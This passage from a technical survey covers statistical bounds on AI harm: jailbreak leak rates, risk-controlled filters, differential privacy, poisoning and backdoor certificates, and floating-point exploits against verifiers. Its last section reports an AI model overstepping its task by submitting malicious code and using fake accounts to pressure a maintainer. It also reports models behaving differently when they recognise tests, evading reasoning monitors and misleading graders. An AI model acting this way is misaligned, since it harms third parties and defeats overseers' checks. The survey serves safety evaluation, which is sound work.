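Bounds on the harm rate for single prompts can be used to bound the share of prompts on which a model exceeds a given rate. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts per task by combining base requests with hostile instructions, and counted those for which BEAVER proved a harm rate above 10%. At 95% confidence, every model exceeded that rate on at least 42% of the prompts designed to extract private email addresses. For insecure code, the share was at least 27% for every model and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B.

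Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER in the Lumos experiments to study how jailbreak prefixes affect leaks of email addresses. They ran it on 50 random prefixes for each of ten base prompts, averaged the lower and upper limits, and added a margin for having sampled only 50 prefixes. The limits on the probability of a safe answer vary widely:

| Base prompt | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
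| First | 60–100% | 79–100% |
| Fourth | 4–95% | 54–100% |
| Fifth | 0–56% | 0–21% |
| Average over all ten | 39–90% | 52–76% |

Llama's result on the fourth prompt is nearly vacuous, but its result on the fifth shows a serious leak. The average for Qwen3-4B also obscures large differences between prompts. On three of the ten prompts, the model leaked an address at least 79% of the time, and on most of the others it was safe at least 78% of the time. The bounds for those three prompts were the same without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak prefixes did not cause the leaks.

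Much of the width comes from the choice of inequality. Chaudhary and colleagues used the empirical Bernstein inequality, which adds 20.9 percentage points for 50 prefixes even if all of them give the same result. The relative-entropy inequality also works for averages of numbers between 0 and 1 and would add only 7.1 points when every value is 0 or every value is 1.

They also sampled one answer per prompt with each model's default settings for choosing tokens and found that 94–99% of answers were safe for both models. This is hard to reconcile with a proved leak rate of at least 24% for Qwen3-4B. They attribute the difference to those settings, because BEAVER covers the unmodified probabilities. That explains the whole difference only if the settings prevent nearly all the leaks on prompts that otherwise leak most of the time. Anyone relying on either figure first needs to know which one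 describes the model as deployed.

### Filters with a target harm rate

The certificates so far measure a fixed system. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead adjusts a system until its expected harm rate is below a target. Suppose a filter gives each answer a danger score and blocks answers above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only reduce the number of harmful answers that get through. The developer tries different thresholds on $n$ fresh examples and chooses the most permissive one for which

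$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $k$ is the number of harmful answers that get through, $\alpha$ is the target, and the same condition holds at every stricter threshold. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next example.

To see why this works, suppose the developer also knew the outcome of the next example and chose the threshold at which the harm rate over all $n+1$ examples was at most $\alpha$. Each example is equally likely to have come last, so the expected harm on the last one is also at most $\alpha$. The real threshold is at least as strict, because the developer sets it as if the next answer will be harmful.

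With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 1%, the filter may let through at most nine harmful answers. A target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 examples, with no harmful answers let through. This is about a third of what the 3/*n* rule requires, because the guarantee is weaker: it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. The threshold chosen from a particular set can therefore let through harmful answers at a rate above the target.

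The filter also blocks harmless answers. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful. One threshold blocks 80% of these and 2% of the harmless answers, so the filter refuses about 6% of requests and 1% still get a harmful answer. A stricter threshold blocks 98% of the harmful answers and 20% of the harmless ones, which cuts the harm rate to 0.1% but raises the refusal rate to about 24%. The theorem limits only the harm rate, so a filter that refuses everything meets any target. A useful certificate should therefore report the refusal rate next to the harm rate.

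In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) try to avoid refusals by rewriting unsafe claims. A guardrail model checks each claim as the language model writes it, and the system deletes any that look unsafe and tries again. The developer tests several settings on calibration data, dividing δ among them, and keeps those that meet the target with high confidence. With a 10% target, the measured risk stayed below 10% on two collections of harmful requests, even with added text designed to break the model's safeguards.

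Kang and colleagues report running times of about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with stored intermediate results, compared with over 40 for generating ten answers and choosing the safest. The harm score also comes from a guardrail model, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that model's scores.

Their main theorem is also worded too broadly. It is stated as a limit on the risk of an individual answer, but the proof limits only the average risk. If 5% of answers have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0, a large calibration set gives a limit just above 5%. One answer in 20 exceeds that limit, however high the stated confidence. The result supports only a claim about the average harm over prompts like those in the calibration set.

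### Estimates below 3/*n*

Some methods produce estimates far below 3/*n* by replacing samples with assumptions. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several of them on transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on inputs drawn from a known distribution. The true rates, measured on about 4.3 billion inputs, were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, for which 3/*n* is about 5 in 100,000.

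*Importance sampling* draws inputs from another distribution $q$, under which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$ and $t$ is the rare token, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{M(x)=t\}\right].$$

For example, if 10% of the new inputs trigger the output and each is 100 million times more likely under $q$ than under $p$, the estimate is 1 in a billion. The formula is exact on average, but with a limited sample the estimate is usable only if the search finds the important triggers. If it finds none, the estimate is 0. The method also requires the exact probability of every input, which nobody knows for real prompts.

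An unbiased estimate of this kind gives a valid lower limit. By Markov's inequality, the true probability is at least δ times the estimate with confidence 1 − δ. The estimate gives no matching upper limit, because the search may have missed a whole class of triggers.

*Activation extrapolation* uses the numbers inside the model instead of searching for triggers. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the model's final activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines each input's first part with every input's second part, turning 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose each part is extremely high on 1 input in 10,000 and extremely low equally often. If the parts are independent, both are extremely high on 1 input in 100 million. If instead the extremes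 always coincide, with each part's sign chosen independently at random, the parts are still uncorrelated but both are extremely high on 1 input in 20,000.

Both methods did better than the best constant guess, and importance sampling was generally more accurate. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a developer who does not know the true harm rate could not make the adjustment.

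In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the estimates without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate probabilities. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, nine steps that each succeed 10% of the time have a combined probability of 1 in a billion. The method generates artificial activity at each step from a distribution fitted to real activity, so its accuracy depends on that fit.

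The new method was less biased. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety evaluator might reasonably prefer overestimates, but this tendency doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is an upper bound.

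### Forecasting from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to the scale of deployment. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model shows the unwanted behavior. These probabilities are more informative than a list of passes and failures because they distinguish a prompt with a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one with a risk of 1 in a billion, even if neither produces harm during the test. They then fit an extreme-value distribution, a standard model for the largest values in a sample, to the riskiest prompts and use it to predict the highest risk among many more prompts.

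The forecasts extended to about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. They rely on the assumption that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the tested range and that future prompts resemble the tested ones. A trigger phrase that appears in one prompt in a million would violate this assumption. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, and the other prompts might show no sign of the problem.

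Jones and colleagues suggest testing how well each curve fits, checking whether the test prompts capture the tail, and adding estimates of uncertainty. They also propose tracking the highest risk among real prompts during deployment. The developer could then update the forecast as new prompts arrive and stop deployment if the risk rises too far.

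## Bounds on the influence of single training records

Some bounds limit how much a model can depend on any one record in its training data. They matter to a patient whose medical notes are in that data and to a developer who suspects that an attacker wrote some of it.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy*, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, compares two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one has an extra record. A randomized training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

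$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

If ε is small, training produces any given kind of model about as often without the record as with it. The factor $e^\varepsilon$ is 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and 2,981 for ε = 8. Here δ is an allowance for outcomes whose probabilities differ by more than this factor, not the failure probability of a statistical bound. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be tiny.

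The standard way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, which Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient for each record separately. This is the change to the weights that would reduce the loss on that record fastest.
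3. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it to a fixed length $C$ if it is longer.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and update the weights with the result.

One record can shift the sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides a shift of that size, much as it hides a small change to an image in randomized smoothing. A program called an accountant then computes the total ε for all steps. Simple addition would give $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ steps. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proved the exact limit, which grows roughly with $\sqrt k$ when each step's ε is small.

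The proof covers the training procedure, so it holds whatever the network's size or design, and nobody has to analyze the finished network. The guarantee also still holds after any later use of the model that doesn't access the training data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states this rule formally.

### From ε to an attacker's success rate

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain record was in the training data. Let $S$ be the set of models for which the attacker answers "yes". The probability of $S$ is the detection rate $t$ if the record was used and the false-alarm rate $a$ if it was not, so the definition gives

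$$t \le e^{\varepsilon}a+\delta.$$

Swapping the two datasets and applying the definition to the models for which the attacker answers "no" gives

$$1-a \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-t)+\delta.$$

Kairouz and colleagues show that these two inequalities, taken over all attacks and pairs of datasets, are equivalent to the definition.

If the attacker is allowed a 1% false-alarm rate and we ignore δ, the first inequality limits detection to 7.39 × 1%, or about 7.4%, at ε = 2. At ε = 8, the first inequality gives a vacuous 2,981%, and the second gives a limit of 1 − 0.99/2,981, or about 99.97%, which guarantees almost no protection.

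Even a detection rate of 7.4% can be useful to the attacker, depending on how many of the people tested were in the training data. If half were, a positive result could be correct 88% of the time, but if only one in a thousand was, it would be correct less than 1% of the time.

### The case for large ε

Developers often accept ε = 8 because smaller values reduce accuracy too much. Gomez and colleagues reproduce results by De and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 classifier was 81.4% accurate at ε = 8 but 56.8% accurate at ε = 1.

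The best defense of such values is that a single pair of ε and δ describes the training procedure badly. The same procedure satisfies the definition for a whole curve of pairs, and an attacker has to respect all of them at once. For DP-SGD, this curve is often almost the same as for telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means a distance μ apart. The limit on detection is then

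$$t \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(a)+\mu\big).$$

For the classifier with ε = 8, μ is 1.57, so an attacker with a 10% false-alarm rate can detect at most 61% of members. The limit from ε and δ alone is more than 99.9%. The table compares the two limits at a 1% false-alarm rate, using the values of μ that Gomez and colleagues give for normal noise at δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Limit from ε and δ alone | Limit from the full curve |
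|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 26% |
| 10 | 99.996% | 37% |

A bound of ε = 8 is informative for DP-SGD with enough noise, though a 26% detection rate is still weak protection for a patient. Values of ε are not comparable at different δ. With Gaussian noise, for example, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is slightly more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

A guarantee with an ε too large to hide a record's presence can still protect the record's contents, and the bound is informative if those contents are hard to guess. Suppose a model trained without someone's record would produce their account number with a probability of 1 in a billion. Training on the record at ε = 8 can raise that probability to at most about 3 in a million, plus δ.

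Developers can sometimes avoid a large ε by starting from a model pretrained on public data. De and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 1 from 56.8% to 94.7% by pretraining on ImageNet. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data.

### VaultGemma

A language model's pretraining data can itself be sensitive. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that it had trained with differential privacy from the start. It was then the largest open model trained this way. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

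The noise explains much of the computation required. Its standard deviation was 0.61 times the clipping length in each of about a billion coordinates, so its total length was about 19,000 times the clipping length. Noise this large would drown out the gradients of a small batch, so Google used about 518,000 sequences per batch, for 100,000 steps.

The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one fact. The training mix could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. Every further copy multiplies the allowed ratio by $e^\varepsilon$, so a sequence that appears five times at ε = 2 has only the protection of ε = 10. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a Google post also called *VaultGemma*, explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but may have learned one that occurs in many. They add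 that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where developers can tell which data belong to which user.

Google tested the model for memorization with about a million training samples. It prompted the model with 50 tokens from each and compared the continuation with the sample's next 50. No continuation matched, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model had memorized some text. By the 3/*n* rule, the memorization rate for samples drawn this way is at most about 3 in a million.

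Repeated text is different. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which has the same training recipe but no privacy and twice the parameters. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is very weak for text with that many copies. (It is also not certain that these passages were in VaultGemma's training data.)

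Quality drops substantially. The table shows scores for answering easy science questions (ARC-E), choosing a plausible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and answering general trivia questions (TriviaQA).

| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B, not private | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B (2019), not private | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

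Relative to Gemma 3, performance drops most on trivia, probably because many facts occur only a few times in the training text, and private training suppresses such facts.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in fine-tuning. The researchers trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on topics from that data. On AI topics, an automatic check found support for 37.7% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure for the untuned model was 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 brought no measurable benefit on those topics.

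In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining. Google's later work has moved toward fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for adapting Gemma models to a company's own data.

### Auditing

The proof gives an upper limit on leakage. An *audit* gives a lower limit by attacking the training procedure and using the detection inequality in reverse:

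$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{t-\delta}{a}.$$

Suppose an auditor trains a small model 1,000 times with a test record and 1,000 times without it, and an attack answers "yes" for 200 of the first group and 10 of the second. The auditor doesn't know the true rates of "yes" answers, but can bound them with Clopper–Pearson limits, as *UniAud* (2025) describes. With 95% confidence overall, the rate with the record, $t$, is at least 17.6%, and the rate without it, $a$, is at most 1.83%. Ignoring δ, ε must then be at least about 2.3. If the developer claims ε = 2, there is a mistake in the proof or the code.

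The same evidence supports a stronger conclusion, but only under the further assumption that the procedure's curve has the normal shape. *SnapAudit* (2025) gives a formula for a lower limit on μ, which in this example is $\Phi^{-1}(0.176)-\Phi^{-1}(0.0183)$, or about 1.16. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that corresponds to an ε of about 5.

Even with a perfect attack, the number of trials limits the ε that an audit can prove. With no errors in 1,000 trials of each kind, the auditor can prove only that ε is at least 5.6. Proving that it is at least 8 would take about 11,000 trials of each kind. Nobody will train a large language model that many times, so methods such as *UniAud* work from a single training run.

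Gomez and colleagues report that, in the worst case, the upper bounds from privacy accountants now nearly match the leakage found by audits in which the attacker may choose the entire training set, often a very unnatural one. A better proof that covers every dataset could therefore improve the bounds only slightly. On ordinary data an audit may find much less leakage, but a low result can mean either that little leaks or that the attack was poor, so it does not replace the upper bound.

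### Voting against poisoned data

A limit on one record's influence also limits *poisoning*, in which an attacker adds or alters training data to change the model's behavior. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) reviews several certificates based on differential privacy. The protection weakens quickly as the attacker inserts more records. Suppose 1% of private training runs at ε = 2 produce a model that gives a particular wrong answer. The guarantee allows one inserted record to raise this to 7.4%, and two to raise it to 55%.

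Voting can cover far more records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ parts, assigning each record by a rule that depends only on that record, then trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. Inserting or deleting a record changes one part and therefore at most one vote. Each switched vote can narrow the lead by two, so an answer with $n_1$ votes against $n_2$ for the runner-up survives about $(n_1-n_2)/2$ insertions or deletions. Replacing a record counts as one deletion and one insertion. The guarantee has no δ and holds whatever the inserted records contain.

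The table shows how many insertions or deletions the method tolerates while at least half of the test images keep a certified correct answer.

| Data | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

A vote among $k$ models cannot be guaranteed against more than $k/2$ changes to the training data, so a strong guarantee needs many models, but each model then learns from less data. For handwritten digits, 20 images per model are enough for an accurate vote. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 makes both the accuracy and the guarantee worse. If the attacker can change only labels, the models can share features learned from all the unlabeled images, and a vote of 1,000 models tolerates 392 changed labels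 at 89.0% accuracy.

According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting among models is within a constant factor of the best possible defense against data poisoning if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

### Poisoning certificates for language models

Text is harder to handle because changing one token changes the context for all later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore let the models vote on each token or short phrase in turn. They also distinguish between guaranteeing that the text stays unchanged and guaranteeing that the models don't produce a particular harmful text, which is often easier.

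The largest test divided 50,000 examples of calls to software tools among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. For the median request, an attacker would need at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, to force a different valid call. The copies' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the untuned model. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, but running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

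Guarantees for open-ended text are much weaker. Basic voting among 20 models tuned on human preferences between answers certified that changing one record could not affect roughly the first six tokens. For nine changed records, it certified at most half a token on average. Actual attacks were far less successful than these bounds allow. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, voting cut the attack's success rate from as much as 49% to below 6%.

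A certificate for pretraining would have to cover at least 250 documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that 250 poisoned documents can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase sets off, which in their case was writing gibberish. The attack worked in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attack with 100 documents was not enough.

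Withstanding 250 inserted documents requires more than 500 models, even if every vote is unanimous. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models gives each one 520 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 26 million parameters, about a fifth the size of the smallest GPT-2.

Ghitu and Wicker avoid this problem by dividing only the fine-tuning data. All 500 of their models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could change every vote, and their certificate does not cover such a backdoor.

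## The assumptions between a proof and a deployed system

Concluding from a bound that a system in use is safe takes four premises:

1. The proof is correct, and it applies to a precisely defined function.
2. The program that people run computes that function.
3. The inputs it receives in use come from the set or distribution that the bound covers.
4. The bounded quantity is the harm that people want to prevent.

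One property proved for ACAS Xu is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers and sensor readings within stated ranges, and it covers only the network's advisories. A collision could still happen because of rounding, a speed outside those ranges, or a pilot who ignores the advice.

The proof itself can be wrong, as it was for Than and Phan's bound on ImageNet error and for Cheng and colleagues' certified radii for prompts. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, can catch such mistakes. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) used a proof assistant called Rocq to check the theory behind a robustness certifier. AI tools helped write the proofs. Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements,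 because a proof assistant cannot check whether these describe the intended problem. The certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterward gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network adds thousands of numbers, in an order that can depend on the processor, the software and how many inputs it handles at once.

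Rounding can break simple properties. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, a common activation function, never decreases as its input grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it sometimes does in 32-bit code.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find false certificates from a complete verifier, MIPVerify. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it. They found the permitted change that came closest to flipping the network's answer, then added tiny random changes until rounding flipped it. They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, testing each with five PyTorch implementations of the same network. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases and at least once for every implementation. Winograd convolution,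 a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

MIPVerify was vulnerable partly because it is so exact. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard could get false certifications from CROWN too when they designed the network themselves.

Murray tested whether slack also protects Lipschitz certificates. On three ordinary image classifiers, a search found false certificates only for specially constructed images and radii of about 2 millionths or less. At the standard radii, it found none among the test images. Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and canceled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but rounding errors grew about a millionfold.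 An existing, formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change made at least 370 (7.9%) of the CIFAR-10 classifier's certificates false.

Murray's certifier prevents this by requiring the margin to exceed the largest effect of the input change plus the largest possible rounding error. The extra requirement reduces certified accuracy only slightly on most of the tested models.

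Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrated in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a malicious supplier can do more damage. They hid a unit in a digit classifier to compute a sum like the one above. The result depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and certain results trigger wrong answers. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another, run on a graphics processor, was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one.

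Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier setups, and all ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed program does not use it. A sound proof has to follow the precision and order of operations in the deployed program, which is practical only if these are fixed. Jia and Rinard suggest instead restricting weights and activations to values so widely spaced that rounding the results removes all the error.

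Rounding also led Ladner and colleagues to change how the 2026 verification competition checks counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the requirements within a small tolerance. Suppose a score must stay above 0 and its true minimum is 0.00005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could correctly prove the property while another submitted a counterexample that the competition would accept.

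Under the new rule, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organizers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. The counterexample refutes other tools' proofs only if the output violates the property without any tolerance applied. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools. When the output is extremely close to the threshold, the verdict still depends on rounding in the organizers' environment.

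Rounding seems to be a minor problem for networks trained in good faith, unless an input is extremely close to the limit of what the verifier can certify. It becomes serious when a buyer relies on a certificate for a network from an untrusted supplier. Sampling avoids the problem because the evaluator runs the actual program, but only if the tested version has the same precision, software and settings as the deployed one.

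### Inputs the bound does not cover

Suppose a test on distribution $P$ limits the harm rate $R_P$, but real requests follow a distribution $Q$. Then

$$R_Q \le R_P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of inputs.

If a model causes no harm in 10,000 trials, the upper bound on its harm rate is about 0.03%. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the test left out, the bound rises to about 1.03%, because the model could cause harm on every one of them. For open-ended text, it is hard even to estimate the share of requests that the test left out, so developers usually cannot apply this correction.

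They can instead draw a fresh sample from the new distribution and compute a held-out bound. But that bound can go out of date, and the theorems of Zhu and colleagues do not cover live online tools or environments that change between training and deployment. For an agent that books travel, a redesigned website could make last week's sample unrepresentative.

Users also adapt to the model. At a harm rate of 3 in 10,000, someone who tries 10,000 prompts from the tested distribution has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If they post the prompt that worked online and enough people copy it, the harm rate in real use rises even though the model has not changed. An evaluator can include an adaptive attacker in the test distribution, as Wang and colleagues did, but real attackers can read the published results and change their methods.

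### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. This cannot happen if the test prompts are a random sample of real ones, because there would be no difference for the model to detect. But most safety tests use invented scenarios, which may contain clues that they are tests.

Suppose a model causes no harm in 10,000 trials, but detects that 9,000 of them are tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1,000 trials provide evidence about its behavior when it doesn't detect a test. The upper limit on its rate of harm in those situations is 3 in 1,000, ten times the limit that all 10,000 trials seem to give. If the model detects every test, the trials give no limit for those situations.

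Evaluators cannot easily count the tests that a model recognizes as tests. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, and warns that this reasoning may stop being legible in what the model writes. A search for phrases such as "this is probably a test" could therefore miss many cases.

A July 2026 security incident shows how much the model's beliefs about its situation can matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

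According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval for the rate is 10–36%. That bound is useful for a test with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, but it does not apply to ordinary customers' requests.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model's reasoning by replaying the incident from just before the attack, with simulated responses in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real to the model's summary of its earlier work. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25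 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it sometimes took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. A model can therefore behave worse if it believes a scenario is fake and better if it suspects an alignment test. An evaluator who knows only that the model suspects something artificial cannot tell whether the measured harm rate is too high or too low.

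Newer Claude models attacked less, and Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often considered that it might be in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the improvement. This matters for deployment because only better training would carry over to situations the model believes are real.

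Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it too often recognized the simulation. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns more generally that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

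More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the tested models could not reliably tell the test transcripts from real deployment data. This is good evidence for those models, but a more capable model might notice differences they missed. Grading a random sample of real conversations avoids the problem, but it can detect harm only after deployment has begun.

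Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model recognized the simulation, partly because some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use. A clean result from a model that recognizes tests is much weaker evidence.

### Bounding the wrong quantity

A certified radius guarantees that an answer is stable, whether or not it is correct. If a safety filter wrongly passes a harmful prompt, a certificate can prove that the filter will also pass every slightly edited version. As Brau and colleagues point out, certifying correctness would require access to the right answer while the model is running, and no current method is close to providing that.

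A similar mistake is to bound what a model says about an action when the danger is in what it does. In the AISI replay, once Mythos 5's summary contained about four pieces of evidence, the model usually said correctly, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked. Ten thousand correct answers would limit the rate of wrong answers to about 0.03%, but the attack rate could still be 100%.

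Six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models.

Most tests also rely on an imperfect grader to decide which answers are harmful. Let $p$ be the true harm rate, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The share of all answers that it flags is

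$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

The second term cannot be negative, so $p \le q/s$.

Suppose the grader flags none of 10,000 answers. With 95% confidence, the rate at which it flags answers, $q$, is at most 0.03%. To estimate $s$, the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, the evaluator gives it 100 answers that people have judged harmful, and it flags 90. The exact lower limit on $s$ is about 83.6%, also at 95% confidence. The true harm rate is therefore at most 0.03% / 0.836, or about 0.036%. The overall confidence is 90%, because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong.

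That correction is small, but it depends on the 100 known cases resembling the harm the model produces. If the model writes subtly insecure code and the grader detects only obvious malware, $s$ could be close to 0 for that model. The limit would then be close to vacuous; an $s$ of 1%, for instance, would raise it to 3%.

A model's reasoning can also mislead the grader. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions.

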